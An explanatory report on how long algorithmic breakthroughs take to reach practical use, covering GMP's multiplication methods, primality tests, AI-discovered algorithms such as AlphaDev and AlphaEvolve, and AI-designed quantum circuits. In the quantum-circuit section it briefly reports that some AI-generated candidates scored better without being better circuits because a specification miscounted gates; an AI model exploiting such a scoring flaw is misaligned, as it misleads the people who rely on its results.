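Harvey and van der Hoeven (2021), in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, call this probably the most widely used method for large integers. They attribute its wide use to the GNU Multiple Precision Arithmetic Library (GMP), a free library that all the major computer algebra systems rely on. The *Multiplication* page of GMP's manual lists seven methods, ordered by the size of the numbers they are used for. The crossover sizes below come from GMP's settings file for an Intel desktop processor (GMP, 2015) and are given in limbs, which are blocks of 64 bits.

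| Method | Steps grow as | GMP uses it from | In decimal digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | n² | 1 limb | 1 |
| Karatsuba | n^1.585 | 26 limbs | about 500 |
| Toom–Cook, three pieces | n^1.465 | 73 limbs | about 1,400 |
| Toom–Cook, four pieces | n^1.404 | 208 limbs | about 4,000 |
| Schönhage–Strassen | n log n log log n | 4,736 limbs | about 91,000 |

Two more elaborate Toom–Cook versions take over at 366 and 430 limbs.

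Most everyday calculations fall in the top row. A 2,048-bit RSA encryption key is 32 limbs long, and decryption programs usually work with its two 16-limb prime factors. The faster methods help people who calculate with much longer numbers, such as mathematicians using algebra software or computing digits of π. Volunteers searching for record primes need FFT-based multiplication to test numbers with tens of millions of digits.

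GMP's *Karatsuba Multiplication* explains why these sizes differ between machines. Suppose the schoolbook method takes aN² + bN + c for N limbs. One level of Karatsuba takes three products of half the length plus some additions, or

¾aN² + (3/2)bN + 3c + dN + e.

If we ignore the fixed terms c and e, the two times are equal at N = (2b + 4d)/a. A chip that halves a, the time for each small product, therefore doubles the crossover size. According to the manual, Karatsuba can be faster from as few as 10 limbs, compared with 26 on the Intel chip.

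The software also matters. *Add Skylake support* (Granlund, 2015), published a few months before the settings in the table, gives settings for the same processor with an older compiler. The crossovers shown in the table were the same, but the first of the two elaborate Toom–Cook versions started at 418 limbs instead of 366. For squaring, GMP's *SQR_FFT_THRESHOLD* (2025) shows that the Schönhage–Strassen method becomes worthwhile at between 1,248 and 3,264 limbs on four test machines.

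### Decades from paper to library

The date when Karatsuba's method was first deployed is uncertain. GMP's release notes don't record when it was added, but they list the three-piece Toom–Cook method as new in version 3.0 and the Schönhage–Strassen method as a new option for very large numbers in version 3.1. Both versions came out before version 4.0, which GMP (2001) announced that December, so Toom's method reached GMP at most 38 years after publication, and Schönhage and Strassen's at most 30. The code in GMP's *Improvements for mpn_mul_fft* has a header dated February 1998, so a working implementation of the Schönhage–Strassen method existed at most 27 years after the 1971 paper.

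These lags overstate how long it took to put the mathematics to use. GMP's copyright notices begin in 1991, so about 20 years of the 30-year lag had passed before the library existed. Researchers had also used related methods earlier. In 1986, David Bailey used FFT-based multiplication to compute 29 million digits of π on a Cray-2 supercomputer.

GMP added the four-piece Toom–Cook method even later, in version 4.3, although it already had the Schönhage–Strassen method, whose running time grows more slowly. The four-piece method helped with a wide range of numbers that were too large for the three-piece method to work well and too small for Schönhage–Strassen.

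### Two theorems that removed less than a factor of five

Martin Fürer improved on the 1971 bound in 2007, after 36 years. His running time grows as

n log n · K^(log* n),

where log* n is the number of times one must take the logarithm of n to get down to 1. It grows extraordinarily slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it equals 5 for every n from 65,537 up to 2^65,536. Harvey and van der Hoeven report that careful optimisation of Fürer's method gives K = 16, and later methods reached K = 4.

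For a billion-bit number, log₂log₂n is about 5, while 4⁵ is 1,024. These factors come from upper bounds with different constant factors, so they do not show that Fürer's method would be 200 times slower, but they give a programmer no reason to expect it to be faster.

Harvey and van der Hoeven then removed the extra factor in a paper they circulated in 2019 and published in March 2021. Their method arranges the pieces of each number in an array with many dimensions, whose side lengths are different primes. It then moves the data to a slightly larger array whose side lengths are powers of two, where the Fourier transforms need very few multiplications. In two dimensions, this could mean moving from a 13 × 11 grid to a 16 × 16 one. Each new entry is a weighted average, mainly of nearby old entries, much as in resizing a photograph, and the program can undo the averaging accurately enough after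 the transform.

The gain comes from the number of dimensions, d. Each level of the Schönhage–Strassen method doubles the data and halves the logarithm. A level of the new method multiplies the work by up to 1,728 but divides the logarithm by about d, and d can be as large as one likes. Harvey and van der Hoeven choose d = 1,729. Each level then takes at most 0.9998 times as long as the one before, and

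1 + 0.9998 + 0.9998² + … = 5,000.

The total is therefore at most 5,000 times a fixed multiple of n log n, however large n is. This bound is enough to prove the theorem, but at a billion bits the Schönhage–Strassen method has only about five levels.

The proof applies to numbers with at least 2^(1729¹²) bits. The exponent is about 7 × 10³⁸, so writing down the number of bits would take about 2 × 10³⁸ digits. Below that size, the published algorithm uses any convenient older method, so its new steps never run on a number that anyone could store. Harvey and van der Hoeven outline changes that would reduce the number of dimensions from 1,729 to nine. If the same formula still applied, the threshold would be 2^(9¹²) bits, which is still far too large.

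This is not a measured crossover size. Harvey and van der Hoeven made no attempt to find a practical version, and they have said they hope that refinements might make one useful for numbers with billions or trillions of digits. They would have very little to gain, though. Suppose a method growing as n log n has a constant factor r times that of Schönhage–Strassen. It wins only when log₂log₂n exceeds r, or when

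n > 2^(2^r).

For r = 5 that is about 4 billion bits, which a laptop can handle. For r = 6 it is about 2 billion gigabytes, and for r = 10 it is more than 10³⁰⁸ bits. According to GMP's mailing list, 16 gigabytes of memory is enough to multiply two numbers of about 3.2 billion digits. Between GMP's crossover at 91,000 digits and 3.2 billion digits, log₂log₂n rises only from 4.2 to 5.1. Real programs also don't go through every level, because they switch to Toom–Cook or Karatsuba once the pieces are short.

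*On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (Harvey, 2026) discusses an AI-generated method that takes slightly fewer than n log n steps. It describes Fürer's improvement as smaller than log log n and the later ones as much smaller still. Neither Fürer's method nor the 2021 one is among GMP's seven multiplication methods. By contrast, *Integer Multiplication in NlogN Time* (2019), a post on Richard Lipton's blog, calls the Schönhage–Strassen method "far from being galactic".

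### Testing a prime with random numbers

Programs that create RSA keys need large primes. They test random odd numbers until they find a prime, which takes about 355 candidates on average at 1,024 bits. Dividing each candidate by every possible factor would take far too long.

The usual test, which Gary Miller and Michael Rabin developed in the 1970s, looks for evidence that a number is not prime. To test 561, write 560 as 16 × 35 and choose a base, such as 2. Then calculate the remainders of 2³⁵, 2⁷⁰, 2¹⁴⁰ and 2²⁸⁰ after division by 561, squaring each time. They are 263, 166, 67 and 1. If 561 were prime, only 1 and −1 could have a square that leaves remainder 1. But 67 does too, so 561 is composite, meaning that it has smaller factors. (It is 3 × 11 × 17, though the test does not find them.)

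A composite number can pass with an unlucky choice of base. Rabin proved that at most a quarter of the possible bases mislead the test, whichever composite number one picks. After k rounds with independent random bases, the chance that a composite number has passed every round is therefore at most

(1/4)^k.

Ten rounds bring this below one in a million, and forty bring it below one in 10²⁴.

The test is usually much more reliable than this bound guarantees, because most composite numbers have far fewer misleading bases. In 1993 Ivan Damgård, Peter Landrock and Carl Pomerance proved that if a random 1,024-bit odd number passes a single round, the chance that it is composite is less than one in a trillion. That result applies only to randomly chosen numbers. Rabin's bound also covers numbers chosen by an attacker, provided the attacker cannot predict the bases. Cryptographers have constructed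 composite numbers that fool programs whose bases are predictable.

Cryptographers accepted this kind of test almost at once. The 1978 paper that introduced RSA recommended a similar test, which Robert Solovay and Volker Strassen had published the year before. Cryptographers had only recently begun to need large primes, and no older method could find them as quickly.

### What certainty was worth

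In August 2002 Manindra Agrawal and his students Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena, at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur, announced the first primality test that is always correct, provably runs in polynomial time and depends on no unproved hypothesis. The test, known as AKS after their initials, answered a famous theoretical question.

AKS builds on the old fact that the middle coefficients of (x + 1)ⁿ are all multiples of n when n is prime, but not when n is composite. The middle coefficients of (x + 1)⁵ are 5, 10, 10 and 5, all multiples of 5. Those of (x + 1)⁴ are 4, 6 and 4, and 6 is not a multiple of 4. A 300-digit number would have far too many coefficients to check, so Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena keep only the remainder after dividing by xʳ − 1, which leaves r coefficients. They proved that a fairly small r is enough if the program also repeats the check with x + 2, x + 3 and so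 on up to a modest limit, and rules out a few easy cases separately.

The first version of AKS took on the order of (log n)¹² steps. Pomerance and Hendrik Lenstra later lowered the exponent to about 6. One Miller–Rabin round takes about (log n)³ steps with schoolbook multiplication. Ignoring constant factors, the improved AKS would take about 27 million times as long as forty Miller–Rabin rounds to test a 1,024-bit number. If the forty rounds took a fiftieth of a second, AKS would take about six days.

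In return, the user would eliminate a risk of at most one in 10²⁴. A hardware fault or a programming error is more likely, and a fault has more time to occur in six days of calculation than in a fiftieth of a second. The security of RSA also depends on factoring being hard, which nobody has proved, so a key could be insecure even if its primes were proved prime.

When mathematicians need a proof that a number is prime, they can use elliptic-curve primality proving, which dates from the 1980s and produces a certificate that another program can check quickly. In practice it is far faster than AKS, although nobody has proved that it runs in polynomial time for every prime. In 2023 it was used to prove that a number with 86,453 digits is prime.

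AKS and the 2021 multiplication theorem faced much the same obstacle. AKS removed a tiny risk of error and the multiplication theorem removed a factor of about 5, but users of the existing methods had hardly noticed either problem. With so little to gain, a new method was worth adopting only if it was almost as fast as the old one, and neither was close.

Even a much faster way to prove that a number is prime may not change this. In 1976 Miller described a version of his test that tries every base up to a fixed limit instead of choosing bases at random. It gave a proof only if the generalized Riemann hypothesis was true, and that hypothesis was proved in 2026. Eric Bach showed that, under the hypothesis, the limit can be 2(ln n)². For a 1,024-bit number that means about a million rounds, roughly 25,000 times the forty that already satisfy most users.

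## Algorithms found by AI that went into production

The 2021 multiplication theorem lowered a step count that matters only for numbers too large to store. Since 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has announced three systems that automatically search for faster methods: AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and AlphaEvolve. Code found by AlphaDev and AlphaEvolve is now in everyday use. Both systems score each candidate by its running time, or by something that closely tracks it, so a method with a huge constant factor scores badly.

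### Propose, run, score, repeat

AlphaEvolve is the most general of the three. As Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, explain, an engineer starts by supplying a working program, marking the parts that may change, and writing an evaluator, which is a script that tests and scores any new version. The search then repeats a loop:

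1. A language model receives good earlier versions and proposes changed code.
2. The evaluator compiles the new version, runs it and checks its answers.
3. It scores the version, for example by running time.
4. A database stores the results, and the most promising versions go into later requests to the model.

Klarna, a payments company, tried nearly 6,000 versions of one program in three weeks. This trial-and-error method works only for problems where a script can check the answers and measure their quality.

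### What happened to AlphaTensor's schemes

AlphaTensor searched for ways to multiply small matrices with fewer multiplications. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) turned the search into a single-player game in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*. A fixed three-dimensional table of numbers describes the matrix multiplication. Any way of writing that table as a sum of simple pieces gives a correct method that uses one multiplication per piece. Checking that the pieces add up to the table proves the method correct.

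Four years later, no company appears to have announced a product that uses these schemes. For 4 × 4 matrices, AlphaTensor improved on earlier methods only in binary arithmetic, where 1 + 1 = 0, so the improvement does not help language models or physics simulations. This limit does not fully explain the lack of products, because Fawzi and colleagues also had AlphaTensor minimise running time on specific hardware. Google also designs its own AI chips, so it could have used the schemes on them without another company's approval. The most likely obstacles are the extra data movement and lost accuracy that limit the use of other fast methods.

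Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (May 2025) presented a scheme that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 when Strassen's method is used twice. That saves about 2% of the multiplications. Applying the scheme recursively to larger matrices would lower the exponent in the operation count from 2.807 to 2.792. The announcement did not list the scheme among the algorithms Google had deployed.

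### Sorting routines in the C++ library

AlphaDev builds a routine one processor instruction at a time, with a neural network guiding the search. Its best-known routines sort three, four or five items. These short routines matter because a program that sorts a long list splits it repeatedly and calls such a routine on the short pieces.

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi et al., 2023) describes one of the shortcuts AlphaDev found. In its last steps, a standard method for sorting A, B and C computes the smallest of all three. An earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C, so computing the smaller of A and B is enough. This reduces the routine from 18 instructions to 17. For five items, AlphaDev needed 42 instructions instead of 46, and for four items it only matched the best known routine, at 28.

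The routines went into libc++, the C++ standard library of the LLVM project, which maintains widely used programming tools. The table shows how much the routines reduced sorting time in tests by Mankowitz and colleagues. The first three columns are for 32-bit whole numbers.

| Items sorted | Intel | ARM | AMD | Intel, numbers with fractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 51% | 60% | 61% |
| 5 | 71% | 61% | 70% | 71% |
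| 16 | 9.1% | 4.6% | 2.7% | 2.1% slower |
| 1,024 | 2.8% | 2.6% | 0.7% | 0.5% slower |
| 262,144 | 1.0% | 1.7% | No clear change | 1.2% slower |

On the Intel chip, the new code saves about a nanosecond per whole number at every length from 16 to 16,384. The total time per number rises from about 10 to 47 nanoseconds over that range, so the saving becomes a smaller share of the total. *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023), DeepMind's announcement, gives a gain of about 1.7% for more than 250,000 items, which matches the ARM figure in the table. The average gain across all nine combinations of processor and number type that the team tested was closer to 1%.

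The large gains on short lists probably came more from branchless code, an older idea, than from AlphaDev's shortcuts. The new routines follow the same sequence of instructions whatever the input, so the processor loses no time guessing which path comes next. Programmers could already write such code using a known design called a sorting network. For four items, AlphaDev did not improve on the best such routine, yet the library's sort became 64% faster on the Intel chip. Almost any good branchless routine might have produced most of that gain.

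Gelmi (2022) submitted the code to LLVM on 24 January 2022 in *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*, proposing it for whole numbers only. Two days later, O'Dwyer (2022) commented in the same thread, assuming that nobody cared much about lists of four items or fewer and thinking that faster sorting of long lists was worth some slowdown on short ones. Klauser (2022) added the code to the library on 8 April, 74 days after Gelmi submitted it. DeepMind's paper appeared 14 months later.

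LLVM's developers have kept changing the sort function since then. According to the project's change history, they withdrew one simplification because it slowed the sorting of small inputs, then restored it in October 2024 because it also fixed a slowdown on larger ones.

AlphaDev also sped up part of a hashing routine, which turns data into a short code so that a program can look it up quickly. The new version is 30% faster for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes, and Google released it in its open-source Abseil library in 2023.

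### AlphaEvolve inside Google

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve on 14 May 2025. By then, a rule AlphaEvolve found had been running for more than a year in Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources that would otherwise go unused.

AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide the large matrix multiplications used to train Gemini, Google's language model, into smaller ones. This made the multiplication routine 23% faster and cut training time by 1%, which implies that the routine had taken roughly 5% of the total. The speedup did not use the 48-multiplication scheme, which Google announced the same day, or any other new multiplication identity.

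AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a matrix-multiplication circuit, and Google's engineers accepted the change for an upcoming version of the company's AI chip, the TPU. The new design had to pass checks that it still gave the same results. AlphaEvolve made FlashAttention, a standard component of language models, up to 32.5% faster, but Google did not say in its announcement whether it had put the faster version into service.

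A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported more uses. In Spanner, Google's distributed database, a new rule for merging stored files reduced write amplification by 20%. Write amplification is the number of bytes the database writes to storage for each byte a user asks it to save. AlphaEvolve's ideas for the compiler, which turns source code into programs, made software take up nearly 9% less storage. Google had also begun to use AlphaEvolve regularly in designing TPUs.

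### Customers outside Google

Google offered AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers in a private preview, which Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, described in December 2025. It opened the service to everyone on 9 July 2026. The customers' results differ a lot in how close they are to routine use:

| Company | Reported result | Stage described |
|---|---|---|
| FM Logistic | 10.4% better warehouse routes, saving over 15,000 km of travel a year | Apparently in operation |
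| Klarna | Training of a large model twice as fast | Applied to a company training pipeline |
| Schrödinger | Molecular simulation models about 4 times as fast | Not stated |
| JetBrains | Programming software 15–20% faster | Engineers still decide what to release |
| Kinaxis | Running time down by over 90% | Early tests on benchmark data |
| Infineon | No figure | First experiments |

Google had published the first three results by 7 May 2026, five months after the December post, although those companies may have started earlier. Kinaxis's figure, the most impressive in the table, is for test data and may not carry over to its customers' problems. Several other AlphaEvolve customers used it to improve forecasts, which is not a computing speedup.

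Nearly all of this evidence comes from Google or from customers quoted in its marketing. Outsiders cannot check the 0.7% figure, because Google has not published the measurements or described how it made them. Companies also have little reason to publicise searches that found nothing. The LLVM code is the main result that outsiders can check, since anyone can download it and repeat the tests.

### Why the lags were so short

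The lags from discovery to deployment are hard to calculate, because Google rarely says when a system found something.

| Method | Earliest dated record | Deployment | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor's schemes | Paper, October 2022 | None announced | Over 4 years so far |
| AlphaDev's sorting | Code submitted January 2022 | In the LLVM library, April 2022 | 74 days |
| AlphaDev's hashing | Announcement, June 2023 | In the Abseil library, 2023 | Unknown |
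| AlphaEvolve's Borg rule | Announcement, May 2025 | By May 2024 | Unknown |
| AlphaEvolve's training routine | Announcement, May 2025 | By May 2025 | Unknown |

The true lag for the sorting code is somewhat longer than 74 days, because AlphaDev found the code before Gelmi submitted it. The code also reached general use through libc++, which is a standard library, though users had to wait for a release that included the change. The lags for the sorting code and the Borg rule are negative if measured from publication, because both were in place a year or more before DeepMind described them.

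The search does much of the programming and testing that normally comes between a theorem and a product. A mathematician can leave other people to write the program and find out where it is faster than existing code. AlphaEvolve starts from an existing program and runs every new version before keeping it. For its shortest sorting routines, AlphaDev mostly counted instructions rather than measuring running time, but for branchless code the correlation between the two was 0.98 or higher.

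Deployment was also easy. A program that calls the C++ sort function needs no changes when the code inside it improves. Google owns Borg and the software that trains Gemini, so it could adopt the new algorithms there without persuading a customer or a standards committee. LLVM's reviewers accepted the sorting code within three months even though Google did not control the project. Google also says that the Borg rule is short, readable code that engineers can understand and debug, which makes it less risky to use in running a data centre.

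Algorithms found by AI have reached production quickly, but their gains are usually small. Most are between about 1% and 30%, often for one routine within a larger job, whereas the FFT made Connes's astronomy calculation thousands of times faster. A company with enough machines can still save a lot from a 1% improvement, and it can repeat the search on other routines.

### Quantum circuits without a machine

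In October and November 2026, AI systems produced much larger improvements in programs for quantum computers. A quantum computer stores data in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and its programs are sequences of operations called gates. On machines that correct their own errors, Toffoli and T gates take up most of the computation, so designers try to use few of these gates, as well as few qubits.

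Shortening a quantum program is harder than shortening an ordinary one. Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026) explain in *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* that a quantum program cannot choose a branch based on an intermediate result. It has to include the gates for every branch, even one that only rare inputs need. It must also undo its temporary calculations, which occupy qubits until then. Gu and colleagues had Anthropic's model Claude propose circuits while a separate program checked and scored them. In seven of eight tasks, the search found circuits that needed fewer Toffoli gates and fewer qubits than the best earlier ones.

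An AI search for quantum circuits has to check circuits that no machine can run, and ordinary computers can test only small or restricted cases. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) therefore had teams of Gemini 4 agents write a formal proof of each circuit's correctness and resource use. They measured resource use by multiplying the number of qubits by the number of T gates.

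| Task | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|
| Arcsine, which turns a sine back into an angle | 290 times |
| Slowing of particles in fusion fuel | 11.8 times |
| A molecule reacting to light | 8.2 times |
| An enzyme that breaks down medicines | 2.5 times |

One of the changes for the light-driven molecule relies on the fact that a carbon nucleus, which has a charge of 6, attracts an electron exactly as six single charges at the same point would. The circuit can therefore give every unit of charge equal weight, which is easier than preparing a different weight for each kind of atom.

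Despite the formal proofs, some candidates got lower scores without a better circuit because of a flaw in how a specification counted Toffoli gates. People or agents had to correct the specification. The enzyme comparison was conservative, however, because Shirobokov and colleagues first applied recent improvements to the older design, which roughly halved the resources it needed. Against the best published figure, the reduction would have been about 5 times instead of 2.5.

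None of these scientific simulations can run yet. Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026) reports that existing machines have hundreds to thousands of qubits, all prone to errors. The simulation of the light-driven molecule covers one femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) and needs 5,616 error-corrected qubits just to represent the molecule's particles. Each of those takes many physical qubits to build. Shirobokov and colleagues expect the first error-corrected machines to be orders of magnitude too small.

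Other searches look for circuits that fault-tolerant quantum computers will need for basic operation. In *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits*, Lahiri and Marquardt (2026) used a language model to design circuits that prepare error-corrected qubits, perform gates on them and move data between error-correcting codes. A program checks exhaustively whether each circuit tolerates faults. These circuits could be useful earlier than the chemistry simulations, because a quantum computer has to do these things before it can run any long program.

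AI-designed circuits can go into use quickly when a suitable machine already exists. By May 2026, Google researchers had used circuits designed by AlphaEvolve to run molecular simulations on Willow, the company's existing quantum chip. Google DeepMind reports that these circuits produced a tenth of the error of earlier, conventionally optimised ones.

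## Which features went with fast, slow and no uptake

The lag from discovery to first deployment ranged from a few months to about 45 years, and six methods seem never to have reached users. The table lists the methods roughly in order of that lag. Numbers in brackets are years since discovery. "By" marks the latest possible date, so the lag is an upper limit (≤).

| Method | Discovery | First working implementation | First deployment | General adoption |
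|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDev's sorting routines | By January 2022 | By January 2022 | April 2022 | April 2022 |
| AlphaEvolve's Borg rule | By May 2024 | By May 2024 | By May 2024 | Google only |
| Van Hoeij's polynomial factoring | By 2001 | By 2001 | 2001 | 2001 |
| First-order linear programming (PDLP) | 2021 | 2021 (0) | By 2022 (≤1) | 2024 (3) |
| Random primality tests | 1976–77 | No date | No date | No date, but the RSA paper advised one in 1978 |
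| Fast Fourier transform | 1963 (Gauss: 1805) | By 1964 (≤1) | No date | By 1979 (≤16) |
| Karmarkar's interior-point method | 1984 | By 1986 (≤2) | By 1989 (≤5) | By 1994 (≤10) |
| Polar codes | 2008 | By 2014 (≤6) | 2019 (11) | 2016 (8) |
| Turbo codes | 1991 | No date | By 2003 (≤12) | About 2000 (9) |
| Compressed sensing in MRI | 2004 | 2006 (2) | 2017 (12½) | 2018 (14) |
| LLL lattice reduction | 1981 | 1983 (2) | By 2001 (≤20) | By 2001 (≤20) |
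| Strassen's matrix multiplication | 1969 | No date | By mid-1990s (≤ about 25) | Not yet (57) |
| Schönhage–Strassen multiplication | 1971 | By 1998 (≤27) | By 2001 (≤30) | By 2001 (≤30) |
| Winograd's convolutions | About 1980 | No date | About 2015 (35) | About 2015 (35) |
| Toom–Cook multiplication | 1963 | No date | By 2001 (≤38) | By 2001 (≤38) |
| LDPC codes | 1960 | No date | By 2005 (≤45) | 2005 (45) |
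| Ellipsoid method | 1979 | No date | None known (47) | None |
| Record-exponent matrix methods | From 1990 | None | None (36) | None |
| AKS primality test | 2002 | No date | None known (24) | None |
| Integer multiplication in n log n steps | 2019 | None | None (7) | None |
| Maximum flow in almost linear time | 2022 | No date | None known (4) | None |
| AlphaTensor's schemes | By October 2022 | By October 2022 | None announced (4) | None |

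When the date of the first working program is known, it is usually early. The FFT, Karmarkar's method, LLL, PDLP and compressed sensing each had one within about two years, and most of the delay came afterwards. Compressed sensing took two years to reach real scan data, 11 more to reach a product with US clearance, and about one more to reach a third large manufacturer. Polar codes entered the 5G standard three years before phones used them. But nine rows have no date for a first program, including LDPC codes, whose decoders needed too much computation for the machines of the 1960s.

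### A gain at the sizes people use

All 16 deployed methods saved time, data or transmitter power on at least some problems users already had, and no other feature separates the used methods from the unused ones so well. Four of the six unused methods clearly offered no such savings. The ellipsoid method, the record-exponent matrix methods, AKS and the n log n multiplication method are all slower than older methods on any input people are likely to have. The other two are harder to judge. The theorem behind the maximum-flow method doesn't establish how fast it really runs, and DeepMind tuned some of AlphaTensor's schemes for particular chips, where they may well have been faster.

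The size of the gain doesn't predict how quickly people adopt a method. By DeepMind's figure, AlphaDev's routines speed up the sorting of lists with more than 250,000 items by only about 1.7%, yet they were in a standard library 74 days after the team submitted them. Winograd's convolutions cut the multiplications for a common image filter by a factor of 2.25 but took 35 years to be adopted.

This predictor is also close to circular, since people avoid methods that don't help them. It is useful only if somebody can measure the gain in advance, and theorems predict it poorly. *Optimization in Theory and Practice* (Wright, 2025) explains that many optimization methods run much faster than their proofs guarantee, often because the proofs make assumptions that are too cautious for most problems. For example, a proof about a downhill search may assume that the slope changes as sharply everywhere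 as it does in the worst spot. LLL, the random primality tests and compressed sensing also beat their guarantees.

The ellipsoid method disappointed people in the opposite way, although its influence on later methods doesn't show up in deployment dates.

### Constant factors and short code

An astronomically large constant factor rules a method out, which is why the record-exponent matrix multiplication methods are not used. The n log n integer multiplication method is not used for a very similar reason, since its new steps start only with numbers too large to store.

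A small constant factor and short code do much less to get a method adopted. Strassen's seven products fit on a few lines, but after 57 years no hardware maker uses them by default. LDPC decoding was also adopted slowly, although it mostly repeats one simple operation. Developers put interior-point solvers, Schönhage–Strassen multiplication and floating-point LLL into standard software even though all three are complicated. Short code probably did help AlphaEvolve's rule for assigning jobs in Google's data centres, because the engineers who run those machines could read it.

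### Customers with a bottleneck

In several of the faster cases, a customer urgently needed the answer. Richard Garwin wanted to detect Soviet nuclear tests, the US Air Force wanted to plan evacuations, and Google wanted to recover idle computers. Demand can also explain why a long wait ended when it did. Image-recognition networks built from small filters became popular in 2014, and programmers were using Winograd's convolutions about a year later.

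But money doesn't guarantee adoption. Companies spend more on multiplying matrices than on almost any other calculation, but Strassen's method still isn't standard. The engineers on the Galileo mission badly needed a better code around 1992, but they built a more elaborate version of the code they already knew. Airlines ignored a linear-programming solver that was 40 times faster until a possible merger made speed essential.

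### Machines that suit the method

Unsuitable hardware accounts for some of the longest waits, including the first 20 years for LDPC codes and the whole period before electronic computers for the FFT. Hardware changes can also make a method less useful. On one chip, NVIDIA's special circuits for multiplying matrices roughly quadrupled the matrix size above which Strassen's method was predicted to be faster than standard multiplication. Hardware helped PDLP, because its main operation suits graphics processors that many companies already owned.

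Faster machines also change which problems people attempt. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, point out that a method whose running time grows slowly with problem size but has a large constant factor may be slower than its rivals at every size people can currently run, then faster once they can run larger ones. As an example, they note that a small version of the Vision Transformer, a modern image-recognition network, performs poorly when given only as much computation as a network from 1989 had. The older design was therefore a reasonable choice at that scale.

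Suitable hardware did not guarantee fast uptake. Compressed sensing ran on MRI scanners that hospitals already had, but it took more than 12 years to become a product. LDPC codes were adopted about 15 years after chips were good enough to run them.

### Who has to agree to the change

The clearest difference in speed is between methods that one team could install alone and methods that needed other organisations to agree.

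| One team could switch | Years to general adoption | Others had to agree | Years to general adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDev's sorting | Under 1 from submission | Polar codes | 8 |
| Van Hoeij's factoring | Before journal publication | Turbo codes | 9 |
| PDLP | 3 | LDPC codes, from rediscovery | About 10 |
| | | Compressed sensing in MRI | 14 |

Drop-in replacements, which a library can adopt without its users changing anything, tended to be taken up quickly. Toom–Cook and Schönhage–Strassen multiplication are drop-in replacements that took decades, but most of that time passed before GMP, the library that made them standard, existed. Strassen's matrix method is not quite a drop-in replacement, because it changes the rounding errors. The n log n multiplication method could be swapped in easily, but it is not faster at practical sizes.

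Approval itself delayed methods less than this comparison suggests. The four US reviews of compressed-sensing products took between 66 and 203 days, while development and hospital testing took years. Standards committees matter more, because a mobile network gets a new set of codes only about once a decade. All four methods that needed approval got it, partly because the table omits some rejected methods. For example, the group that wrote the satellite television standard compared seven codes and chose one, and the table doesn't list the other six.

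### Incumbents that improve

The four clearly unused methods competed with existing methods that worked well. Users of the simplex method rarely met its worst case, and people choosing primes for encryption keys accepted an error risk of one in 10²⁴. By contrast, the FFT replaced a direct calculation that was too slow to be practical for long signals.

Karmarkar's method is the main exception. Margaret Wright recalls that the simplex method was once so dominant that using a barrier method for linear programming was "unthinkable", but Karmarkar's method reached outside customers within five years. It didn't replace the simplex method, and *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* still lists the two as the most commonly used algorithms for linear programs.

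Established methods can also improve while a new one is being developed. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, one study found that better algorithms made linear-programming solvers nine times faster over two decades, and solvers for problems with whole-number answers about 50 times faster. A new linear-programming method that started out five times faster than its competitors but never improved would therefore have ended up slower than the average competitor.

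### Promoters, free code and patents

The FFT had unusually good promoters. Garwin made telephone calls about it, IBM advertised it, and Cooley mentions that a colleague, Howard Smith, wrote it out in APL. No machine could run APL yet, but seminar audiences could study the algorithm in it. An entry on Cooley in the National Academies' *Memorial Tributes* (2019) also credits timing, since digital computers were improving fast when publication put the method in the public domain.

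Publicity did not get methods adopted when they were too slow, as with the ellipsoid method, which the *New York Times* covered, and AKS, which answered a famous question. AT&T promoted KORBX heavily but sold so few that Robert Bixby called it largely unsuccessful, while a rival program's free source code helped spread the same mathematics. Promotion seems to matter most for good methods that few people know about. Philip Rudnick had a working FFT program but told nobody, and researchers forgot Michael Tanner's 1981 paper on LDPC decoders.

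Whether a breakthrough was patented predicts very little about how quickly it was taken up. Karmarkar's method, turbo codes, polar codes and compressed sensing all involved patents, and all reached users within about 13 years. Several breakthroughs with no known patent trouble took much longer. A patent helped close one small company that sold interior-point software, but its founders were soon selling a similar program through CPLEX.

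### What people could see at the time

| Feature | Visible at discovery | Visible only later |
|---|---|---|
| Gain at current sizes | An astronomically large constant factor | How well LLL would run in practice |
| Hardware | Whether existing machines could run the method | That new chips would help LDPC codes and hurt Strassen's method |
| Demand | Customers who already had a bottleneck | New uses, such as neural networks for Winograd's convolutions |
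| Agreement | Whether other organisations had to switch too | Which side would win in a committee |
| Incumbent | Its speed at the time | How much its developers would improve it |

People at the time could therefore identify some methods that were certain to fail and some that would succeed quickly. They were much less able to predict the long waits, because those usually ended when something new appeared, such as a cheaper chip, a software library or an unforeseen use.

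Papers often omit even facts that researchers could have worked out at the time. In Sherry and Thompson's collection, only 11% of papers gave the number of steps with constant factors included. Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025) examined more than 800 algorithms in *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* and found that only 14% of the papers introducing them analyzed how much memory they need. That omission can hide a serious drawback, because for 17% of the problems they studied, getting the slowest growth in running time means accepting a higher memory requirement.

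Small inputs can hide an advantage too, as they did with the early forms of the FFT.

### What 113 families of algorithms show

Sherry and Thompson studied a much larger sample, not chosen by fame alone. They took about one textbook per decade from each of 11 fields and included a problem if a textbook author thought it important and at least one research paper addressed it. This gave 113 families with about eight algorithms each. Most of those algorithms did not lower the worst-case growth rate, and families averaged 1.44 improvements after their first algorithm.

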